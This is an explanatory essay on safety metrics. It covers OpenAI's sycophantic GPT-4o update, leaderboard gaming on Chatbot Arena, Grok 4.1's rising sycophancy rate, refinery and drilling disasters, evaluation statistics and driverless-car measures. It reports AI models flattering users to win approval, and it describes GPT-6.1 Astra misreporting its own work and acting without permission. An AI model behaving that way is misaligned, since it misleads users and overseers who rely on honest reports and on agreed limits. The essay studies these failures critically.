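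Two changes to training can each appear harmless when tested separately but together favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering reply earns more when *w* is above one third. Starting from *w* = 0, either of two changes that each shift 0.2 of the weight to feedback would leave the honest reply ahead, but making both would raise *w* to 0.4 and put the flattering reply ahead.

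### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

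User approval had therefore influenced the model twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice between candidates. An A/B test that measured approval could hardly reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets without live users, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. The lack of a sycophancy test is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

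Accounts of what the human testers said differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test notes never used the word "sycophancy". But if the people who approved the launch knew what the testers meant, they decided which evidence to trust rather than overlooking the problem.

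OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

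OpenAI described the restored version, called GG, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If this is right, OpenAI put measured gains ahead of a behaviour problem for the second time in a week, and by then it knew about the problem.

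OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably a better proxy, since flattery can become tiresome, but some people stay attached to a flattering chatbot. HH had already done well on daily return visits, a longer-term measure than thumbs-up ratings. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate GPT-4o on their own computers so they could keep using it, and these users would presumably rate it highly for long-term satisfaction.

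In its second explanation, published on 2 May, OpenAI announced changes to its release rules. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to stop a launch when indirect measurements or qualitative signals pointed to a problem, even if the A/B tests had gone well. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

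OpenAI's commitment on qualitative signals most directly addresses what went wrong, because it allows a release to be stopped over a concern that no metric supports. However, OpenAI didn't say how strong a tester's objection had to be, or who could insist on it.

### Usage goals and later releases

Press reports suggest that the pressure to raise usage continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

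The Journal obtained another memo, from December 2025, in which Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, he wanted "better use of user signals". Tangermann interprets this as wanting more engagement even if it meant more sycophancy, which goes beyond the quoted words. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but you can't tell a useful habit from a compulsive one by the return rate. A usage goal also doesn't prove that anybody weakened a safeguard to meet it.

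OpenAI's handling of an earlier study suggests that safety findings also had to meet a higher standard of evidence. Its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may use ChatGPT more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months. The criticism may have been fair, but a break reminder is an easy precaution, and the A/B tests behind HH were no better evidence about users' wellbeing.

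Some evidence suggests that the new release rules had an effect. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

A clearer test came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, points out that this doesn't sound like a model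 going rogue. Before May 2025, OpenAI had not treated ordinary behaviour problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

The cancellation is only a partial test of the commitment, however. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests, so the people who wanted to stop it had results to support their case. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would cancel a model that passed every test and pleased users but seemed wrong to a few testers. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and might have cancelled the release even without the 2025 rules.

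### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In the same December memo, Altman wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM [A]rena". This public leaderboard, long known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by user approval. Visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength, π, by assuming that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). It then converts these strengths to scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

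Some companies privately tested many models on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million comparisons and found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclosed that Cohere had also submitted models.

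Publishing the best of 27 scores inflates the result, as with the twenty checkpoints, but here the inflated score goes on a public leaderboard. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

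The organisers, Arena, replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. They were right, but a company that keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Singh and colleagues' simulations are an unreliable guide to the size of the benefit, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, which they had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A lead of that size means winning only 51.6% of votes. Arena's estimate is believable, because a rough calculation for 50 identical models, treating each vote as a coin toss, gives about 14 points.

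Arena also pointed out that this bonus disappears as new votes come in. But companies announce their rankings at launch, when the bonus is largest. Arena therefore planned that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, the score would be labelled "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. It rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would keep every submitted score public.

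Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use in training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They compared its replies with Llama 3.1 8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and tested its general knowledge on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
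|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues infer that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. This goes a little too far, because fine-tuning on conversations seldom teaches a model many new facts, and the model may have become better at conversation generally. Arena added that an AI judge decided the wins rather than human voters. The experiment still makes it likely that developers with more of the site's data can raise their scores there, especially since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

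Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in early April 2025, but people who tried the released model didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says this was probably because Meta had submitted a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". More votes could not have corrected this, because voters weren't judging the released model.

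Arena argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best models. That is true if voters prefer the models that serve users best, but a voter who compares two replies for a minute may not notice that the friendlier one is wrong.

### Grok 4.1

xAI's Grok 4.1 gained approval and became more sycophantic at the same time. For two weeks in November 2025, xAI gave early versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons with the model it was replacing. Users preferred Grok 4.1 64.78% of the time, according to the launch announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). The model also took the top two places on the Arena leaderboard, though Google's Gemini 3 overtook it within hours with a score of 1501, as VentureBeat reported. Both versions led EQ-Bench3, which tests empathy and social skill in 45 role-played scenarios with an AI judge.

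The model card, published the same day, gives results on the test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena result | 33rd place | 1483, 1st place | 1465, 2nd place |
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The sycophancy rate roughly tripled, and the honesty score also got slightly worse. As with honesty, xAI wrote that its training had reduced sycophancy, presumably from an even higher rate. Unlike OpenAI in April 2025, xAI had measured sycophancy by the time it announced the model. But its framework set no limit on sycophancy, so the increase couldn't cause the model to fail.

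The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence made the model more eager to please. This is plausible because xAI used reinforcement learning to optimise Grok's style and personality, with other AI models as graders, and graders that reward warmth could easily reward agreement too. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way.

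The published figures can't confirm that personality training made Grok 4.1 more sycophantic, because xAI changed many things between the two models and didn't report results for a version with every change except that training. Grok 4.1 might instead have become less confident in its facts, and so more likely to accept a user's wrong answer, without a greater tendency to please users. The figures also don't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them. The version without reasoning was more sycophantic than the version with reasoning but had a lower Arena score. If flattery simply won votes, it would have scored higher, although reasoning probably improves replies in other ways too.

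xAI could test the explanation by measuring sycophancy at several checkpoints during the personality training. It could also look separately at the blind comparisons in which the user had a fact wrong. If Grok 4.1 won more often in those conversations when it accepted the mistake, its preference score was partly a reward for sycophancy.

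## Leading and lagging indicators in industrial safety

Oil refineries, chemical plants and drilling companies set numerical safety targets long before AI companies did, and investigators have examined their failures in much more detail. These industries divide safety indicators into two kinds. A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as the number of fires at a refinery in a year. A leading indicator measures, before harm occurs, whether safeguards work, such as the share of pressure-relief valves that pass a test.

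*Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) explains that the terms come from economics, where a leading indicator is supposed to anticipate a turning point. They are harder to apply in a refinery, where the same event can be both leading and lagging. Suppose a corroded pipe leaks a few litres of petrol and nobody gets hurt. The leak is an outcome for the maintenance manager, because maintenance should have prevented it, but a warning for whoever is responsible for preventing explosions. *Better PSM Metrics* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) describes an industry scheme that classifies near misses as lagging indicators because they really happened, but also treats them as good evidence of conditions that could lead to a severe incident.

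### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the liquid had reached 158 feet when the control system showed 7.9 feet. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel.

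The refinery had been unusually safe by the measure BP watched most closely, its recordable injury rate. This rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, was a third of the industry average. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

The injury rate mostly reflects personal safety, which covers hazards to individuals such as falls and vehicle accidents, rather than process safety, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) points out that nobody would judge an airline's flight safety by how often its staff get injured. Similarly, a refinery can lower its injury rate by providing handrails and gloves even while its pipes corrode.

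The CSB's figures show how differently the measures moved, and which of them affected the bonus that most of the workforce received.

| Measure at Texas City | Result | Counted towards the bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in mid-2004 | Yes |
| Deaths | 3 in 2004 | No, the injury rate excludes them |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | No |
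| Process-safety tasks completed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Not since 2003 |

Cost-cutting determined 50% of this bonus and the injury rate 10%. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environmental measures typically counted for less than 20%, and none of these measures covered process safety. Bonuses went up after 2004, even though three workers had died that year.

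Hopkins thinks the bonus formula directed attention to injuries even though they had a weight of only 10%, because a bonus is also a form of praise. The refinery's process safety manager said that completion of process-safety tasks had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus calculation, which is some further evidence that the formula mattered. However, BP was also under pressure to cut costs at the time, and a refinery with less money and fewer staff will complete fewer tasks regardless of its bonus formula.

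Budget cuts were probably a more important cause of the disaster than the choice of indicator. The refinery's owners had cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. In late 2004 BP executives asked for a further 25% budget cut, and the head of the refinery managed to reverse less than half of it. Some people also recognized the danger despite the low injury rate. A 2002 study had warned of a possible major incident after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

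The injury rate gave executives a reason to discount these warnings, much as good A/B tests did at OpenAI. BP's head of safety for refining told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but hadn't, because injury rates had improved. The Baker Panel reached a similar conclusion about all five of BP's US refineries, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. BP had reduced injuries and mistaken this for evidence that its plants were safe.

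### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Managers from both companies had gone aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

In its statement to shareholders the following April, Transocean explained how it had calculated executives' bonuses for 2010. Safety made up 25% of the cash bonus, and the company assessed it with two measures. One was the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The other gave each incident a score for how badly it could have hurt people and added up the scores. By these standards, Transocean wrote, it had "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Executives received about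 two thirds of the maximum safety bonus.

An incident rate can improve in a year with a disaster because it counts injuries without weighing their severity. In a company with 18,000 full-time workers, eleven deaths would add about 0.06 to the rate, the same as eleven cuts that needed stitches. A small drop in ordinary accidents elsewhere in the company could easily cancel that out. The second measure was supposed to take severity into account, but it covered potential injuries throughout the company, so it could also improve in such a year.

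After an outcry, Transocean said that some of its wording "may have been insensitive", and its senior executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families. In 2009, the company had withheld executives' bonuses after four workers died. Its board could evidently overrule the formula, which makes the decision to apply it in 2010 harder to excuse.

### Chance and under-reporting

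Injury rates are also a poor basis for bonuses because they are noisy. In a 2021 article, construction safety researcher Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of records from large construction companies. They concluded that changes in recordable injury rates were 96% to 98% random and found no discernible relationship between these rates and deaths.

A site with 500 full-time workers and a true rate of one injury per 100 workers should expect five injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, chance alone will produce three or fewer in about a quarter of years. The site will then report an improvement of at least 40%, and may pay a bonus for it, even though the site is no safer.

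Much larger samples can reveal a relationship. Across almost 25,000 mining sites over 12 years, sites that reported more injuries and near misses tended to have more fatal events later. But a pattern across thousands of mines may be far too weak to distinguish a good manager from a lucky one, so it doesn't justify basing annual bonuses on injury rates. At Texas City, the problem was that the injury rate measured the wrong hazard, not that it was noisy. A large refinery is unlikely to have an injury rate a third of the industry average by chance, so the measure was probably precise enough there.

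People can also lower an injury rate by reporting fewer injuries. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 22% of manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts and industry officials told it that such rewards might discourage reporting. This is plausible, especially when a whole crew loses its bonus because one member reports an injury, but the office found little research testing it.

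In a 2009 survey of occupational health practitioners, more than a third said companies or workers had pressured them to undertreat an injury so that it wouldn't have to be recorded. If a nurse bandages a cut that needs stitches, the worker gets worse care and the injury rate becomes less accurate, as Campbell's law predicts. The survey can't show how much of this pressure came from bonuses for low injury rates, because companies also want low rates to win contracts and reduce insurance costs.

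### Pairs and tiers

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed using leading and lagging indicators in pairs. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, describes how to choose a pair for each important control. For inspection and maintenance, the steps are roughly these:

1. Describe success: no safety-critical equipment fails because parts have worn out.
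2. Choose a lagging indicator that directly shows whether this is happening, such as the number of failures caused by wear, and investigate every failure.
3. Choose a leading indicator for the work that matters most, such as the percentage of critical equipment inspected on schedule.
4. Set a tolerance, the shortfall at which senior managers have to be told. The management team sets it, not the person responsible for the inspections.

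A pair of leading and lagging indicators is most useful when one looks good and the other looks bad. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps failing, the inspections probably don't work. If inspections are late but nothing fails, HSE suggests the company is probably measuring something too far from the control that matters.

When serious failures are rare, a manager who takes a year without one as proof that late inspections didn't matter could cut inspections that help prevent failures. A plant that averages one serious failure every five years will have none in about 82% of years, so a year with late inspections and no failures may just be lucky.

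In the United States, the CSB responded to Texas City by asking the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, to help develop a standard set of indicators. The result, API RP 754, came out in 2010 and sorts the indicators into four tiers. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* gives the usual labels for the tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious losses of containment | Lagging |
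| 2 | Less serious losses of containment | Lagging |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits | Leading |
| 4 | Whether people do safety work, such as inspections and training | Leading |

Tier 3 would have been valuable at Texas City. In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level instrument's range. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. The industry's metrics guide, CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), also grades Tier 1 events by severity, so that a catastrophe counts for more than a less severe event.

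People often draw the tiers as a pyramid, with many small events at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. Mazri objects that this assumes a fixed statistical relationship between the levels. That assumption comes from early research on workplace injuries, and nobody has shown that it holds for process accidents. A refinery could halve its late inspections without halving its risk of an explosion. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) also warns that even leading indicators do not predict the future.

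### Does the label matter?

The Baker Panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks the panel misidentified the problem, which was that the injury rate measured personal safety, not that it lagged. The main new measure the panel proposed, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, is also a lagging indicator.

He also found that HSE's guide sorted the same measures in three incompatible ways: by a formal definition, by examples that didn't always follow that definition, and by a general rule that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging ones measure outcomes.

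| Measure | By the definition | By most of the examples | By inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms tested on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins judges a measure by whether it shows that the controls work, and all three measures of alarms have some bearing on this. He considers failures in use the best guide when there are enough of them to calculate a meaningful rate, since each one brings the plant closer to an accident. When they are too rare, a company should measure earlier events, such as failed tests, going back only as far as it must to find something it can count. If Chinese coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, the extra audits would not show that safety had improved.

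This rule is about measuring performance, and a company still has to act on warnings that it can't turn into a rate. A gas plant in Longford, Australia, had an unusual incident involving very low temperatures before an explosion there. That one incident was useless as an annual statistic, but someone should have investigated it.

The journal *Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper with a large set of responses, which Mazri divides into two camps. One wanted to keep the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. The other thought different questions mattered more, such as whether indicators help an organisation learn. In his reply, Hopkins identified two competing versions of the distinction. In one, an indicator is leading or lagging relative to a particular safeguard, so a leak is a lagging indicator for maintenance. In the other, the dividing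 line is always the loss of containment, and any indicator that precedes it is leading. He argued that people applied neither version consistently.

Mazri goes further and concludes that whether a measure is leading or lagging depends on who uses it and for what, as in the example of the leaking pipe. But he also thinks managers are right to want early warning, and that HSE's pairs make it easier to check whether a leading indicator is useful, because each pair covers a single control. A company can find out whether regular inspection prevents worn valves much more easily than whether it prevents explosions.

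There is little evidence for any of these schemes. *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature and found little empirical research. Nobody had yet demonstrated the logical connection between leading and lagging indicators that one would expect if the distinction were sound. This supports Hopkins's doubts about the labels, but it also means his own ranking of measures rests mostly on argument and case studies.

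### Gaming the leading indicators

Companies that replace injury rates with leading indicators can still be tempted to improve the number without improving safety. A company that rewards completed inspections may get quick ones, because a glance at a valve counts the same as a two-hour test. Even a thorough inspection doesn't repair the faults it finds.

In March 2004, for example, a furnace pipe at Texas City burst and caused a $30 million fire. Workers had found during a maintenance shutdown that the piping was dangerously thin, but nobody repaired it before the unit restarted. Under a metric that counts inspections, this one would have been a success. Similarly, before the 2005 explosion, managers knew that the tower's level instrument was faulty but started the unit anyway.

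Paperwork was no more reliable. The CSB found that staff had ticked off steps in the startup procedure without completing them and had marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. The refinery also recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour in 2004. By most definitions this count is a leading indicator, but the observers rarely looked at anything related to process safety.

Hopkins thinks measures of activity are especially easy to distort because nobody has to lie. A manager can put more people through a training course by shortening it, and honestly believe this is efficient. A team can close more of an auditor's recommendations by doing less about each one. Understating the number of equipment failures, however, takes at least a little dishonesty.

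The difference is real but smaller than he suggests. Staff who consider a failure minor or fear blame can leave it out of the count without thinking of the omission as lying. The vent system that released the liquid at Texas City had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Even an honest count needs careful definitions. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but excluded a burning rubbish bin in an office.

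The panel wanted a significant part of refinery managers' pay to depend on process safety. Hopkins agreed in principle, but advised companies to investigate a poor score on an activity measure before penalising anyone for it, since the team may lack the people to do the work. He also wanted senior managers' goals to cover things they control. A personnel manager can't do much about gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical jobs are properly staffed. Such goals don't have to be numerical. At one company he studied, the chief executive wrote individual objectives for senior managers and judged how fully each manager had met them, much as Microsoft's board does for part of its executives' bonuses.

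## Leading and lagging indicators for AI models

AI companies also have both leading and lagging indicators. They can test a model and its safeguards before release and count what went wrong in real use afterward, although for a chatbot this counting means searching an enormous number of private conversations.

| Measure | Kind | When results arrive | A way to improve only the number |
|---|---|---|---|
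| Evaluation score | Leading | Within hours | Train on similar prompts |
| Share of attacks that a safeguard stops | Leading | Hours to weeks | Hire weaker attackers |
| Time to fix a reported fault | Leading | Days to weeks | Close reports before the fix works |
| Prevalence: the share of real replies that are harmful | Lagging | Days after release | Narrow the definition of harm |
| Incidents | Lagging | Unpredictable | Investigate less |
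| Confirmed misuse | Lagging | Weeks to months | Look for it less |

Some measures can be both leading and lagging indicators, as with the leaking pipe in a refinery. A slow repair is a warning to users but an outcome for the manager of the repair team.

The main advantage of leading indicators as targets is speed, since a team can run an evaluation on every checkpoint and change the model the same day. For AI, managers' usual complaint that lagging indicators are slow and rest on too few cases is true only of rare harms. A popular chatbot has more conversations about self-harm in a day than most evaluations have prompts. But in any given year there will probably be no biological attacks carried out with a chatbot's help, whether or not the safeguards work, so a bonus for keeping the number at zero would mostly reward luck.

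### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to *n* test prompts. If every reply has the same probability *p* of being harmful and the replies are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. A model that passes all 1,000 could therefore still fail on up to 3,000 of a million comparable requests. This is an upper bound, and the actual number may be much lower. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the company would need about three million replies without a failure.

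Test prompts are rarely independent, because evaluation developers often write one prompt and reword it several times. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 ideas with ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, the test amounts to 100 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate is then 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million.

Engineers can also reach zero failures by fixing each one and running the same prompts again until none remains, in which case the formula no longer applies. Real requests may also differ from the test prompts, and once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can copy it.

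### Driverless cars and the miles problem

Among AI systems in real use, driverless cars have the best-measured safety, because a crash is fairly easy to recognise and companies can count the miles driven.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied the same zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

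Even that assumes no deaths. If deaths do occur, a company has to observe about 96 of them to estimate the rate to within 20%, because the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years, and safer cars would take even longer.

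Companies and regulators therefore looked for events that happen more often. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a RAND report requested by Uber, sorted the options into leading and lagging measures. The lagging measures were crashes, injuries, deaths and the cost of damage. The leading measures were traffic violations, "roadmanship" (driving without creating hazards and responding well to hazards created by others) and disengagements, when a human takes over from the car or the system switches itself off. The researchers wanted every measure to be valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable".

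Disengagements failed the last requirement badly. California made companies report them every year, and some used the figures as advertising. Waymo (2019), the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, announced that it had halved its rate in 2018, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and its rival Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). That 8% gap is weak evidence of which cars were safer, because the two companies didn't drive the same roads or give their test drivers the same instructions.

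In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith explained that a company could win the comparison by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and doing its real testing in another state. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt complained that the measure was pushing companies towards easier places. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over just as a courtesy to other road users.

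Test drivers could also improve the number by waiting longer before taking over, which would make the test more dangerous. Companies can replay each disengagement in a simulator and count only those that prevented a crash or another hazard. Waymo did something like this for its California reports. But Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that the count then depends on the simulator's quality, and that drivers who know about the rule may take over too readily.

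A bad disengagement rate could still be a useful warning, even though it made little sense to compare Waymo with Cruise by this measure. Cars that need intervention every few miles depend on an alert human. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, where The New York Times reported that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention.

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report takeovers only when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, cars that get stuck, and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Takeovers that a test driver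 makes out of caution no longer count, but someone has to decide what counts as a malfunction. And if a company set a strict target for reducing hard braking, engineers might make a car brake too gently.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has since driven far enough for lagging indicators to be informative. It compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

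| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Three crashes are enough to support a conclusion because the difference from the human figure is so large. A fleet with a true average of nine crashes would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and even nine would be roughly 85% below the human figure.

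The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is enough only if nobody dies.

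Waymo's crash record also combines many versions of its software. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a dangerous fault in last month's update would barely show in a total collected over years. The problem is worse for AI companies, which may replace a model after a few months. Waymo decides whether to release new software based on tests and a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

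Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

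The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they examined. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish their mileage. Similarly, if an AI company reports 50 incidents but not the number of conversations, readers can't calculate an incident rate.

Even good crash data become available only after people have been hurt. TRL, a British transport research company, argues that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators because no single measure based on traffic safety statistics is sufficient.

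### Facebook's proactive rate

A safety percentage can mislead when it has the wrong denominator. For years Facebook reported a "proactive rate" for hate speech, which was the share of the posts it acted against that it had found before any user complained. The rate rose from about 24% in late 2017 to about 97% in 2021.

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal estimates by Facebook employees, who had calculated that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the site.

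Both figures could be right. If users see 1,000 equally popular hateful posts and Facebook removes 50, of which its software found 48, the proactive rate is 96% but the share removed is 5%. The other 950 posts don't affect the proactive rate. If users reported ten more posts and Facebook removed those too, the proactive rate would fall to 80%, even though slightly less hate speech would remain on the site. A manager with a target for the proactive rate would therefore benefit from making complaints harder to file. According to the Journal, Facebook did make hate speech harder to report in 2019, as part of an effort to save money on human reviewers.

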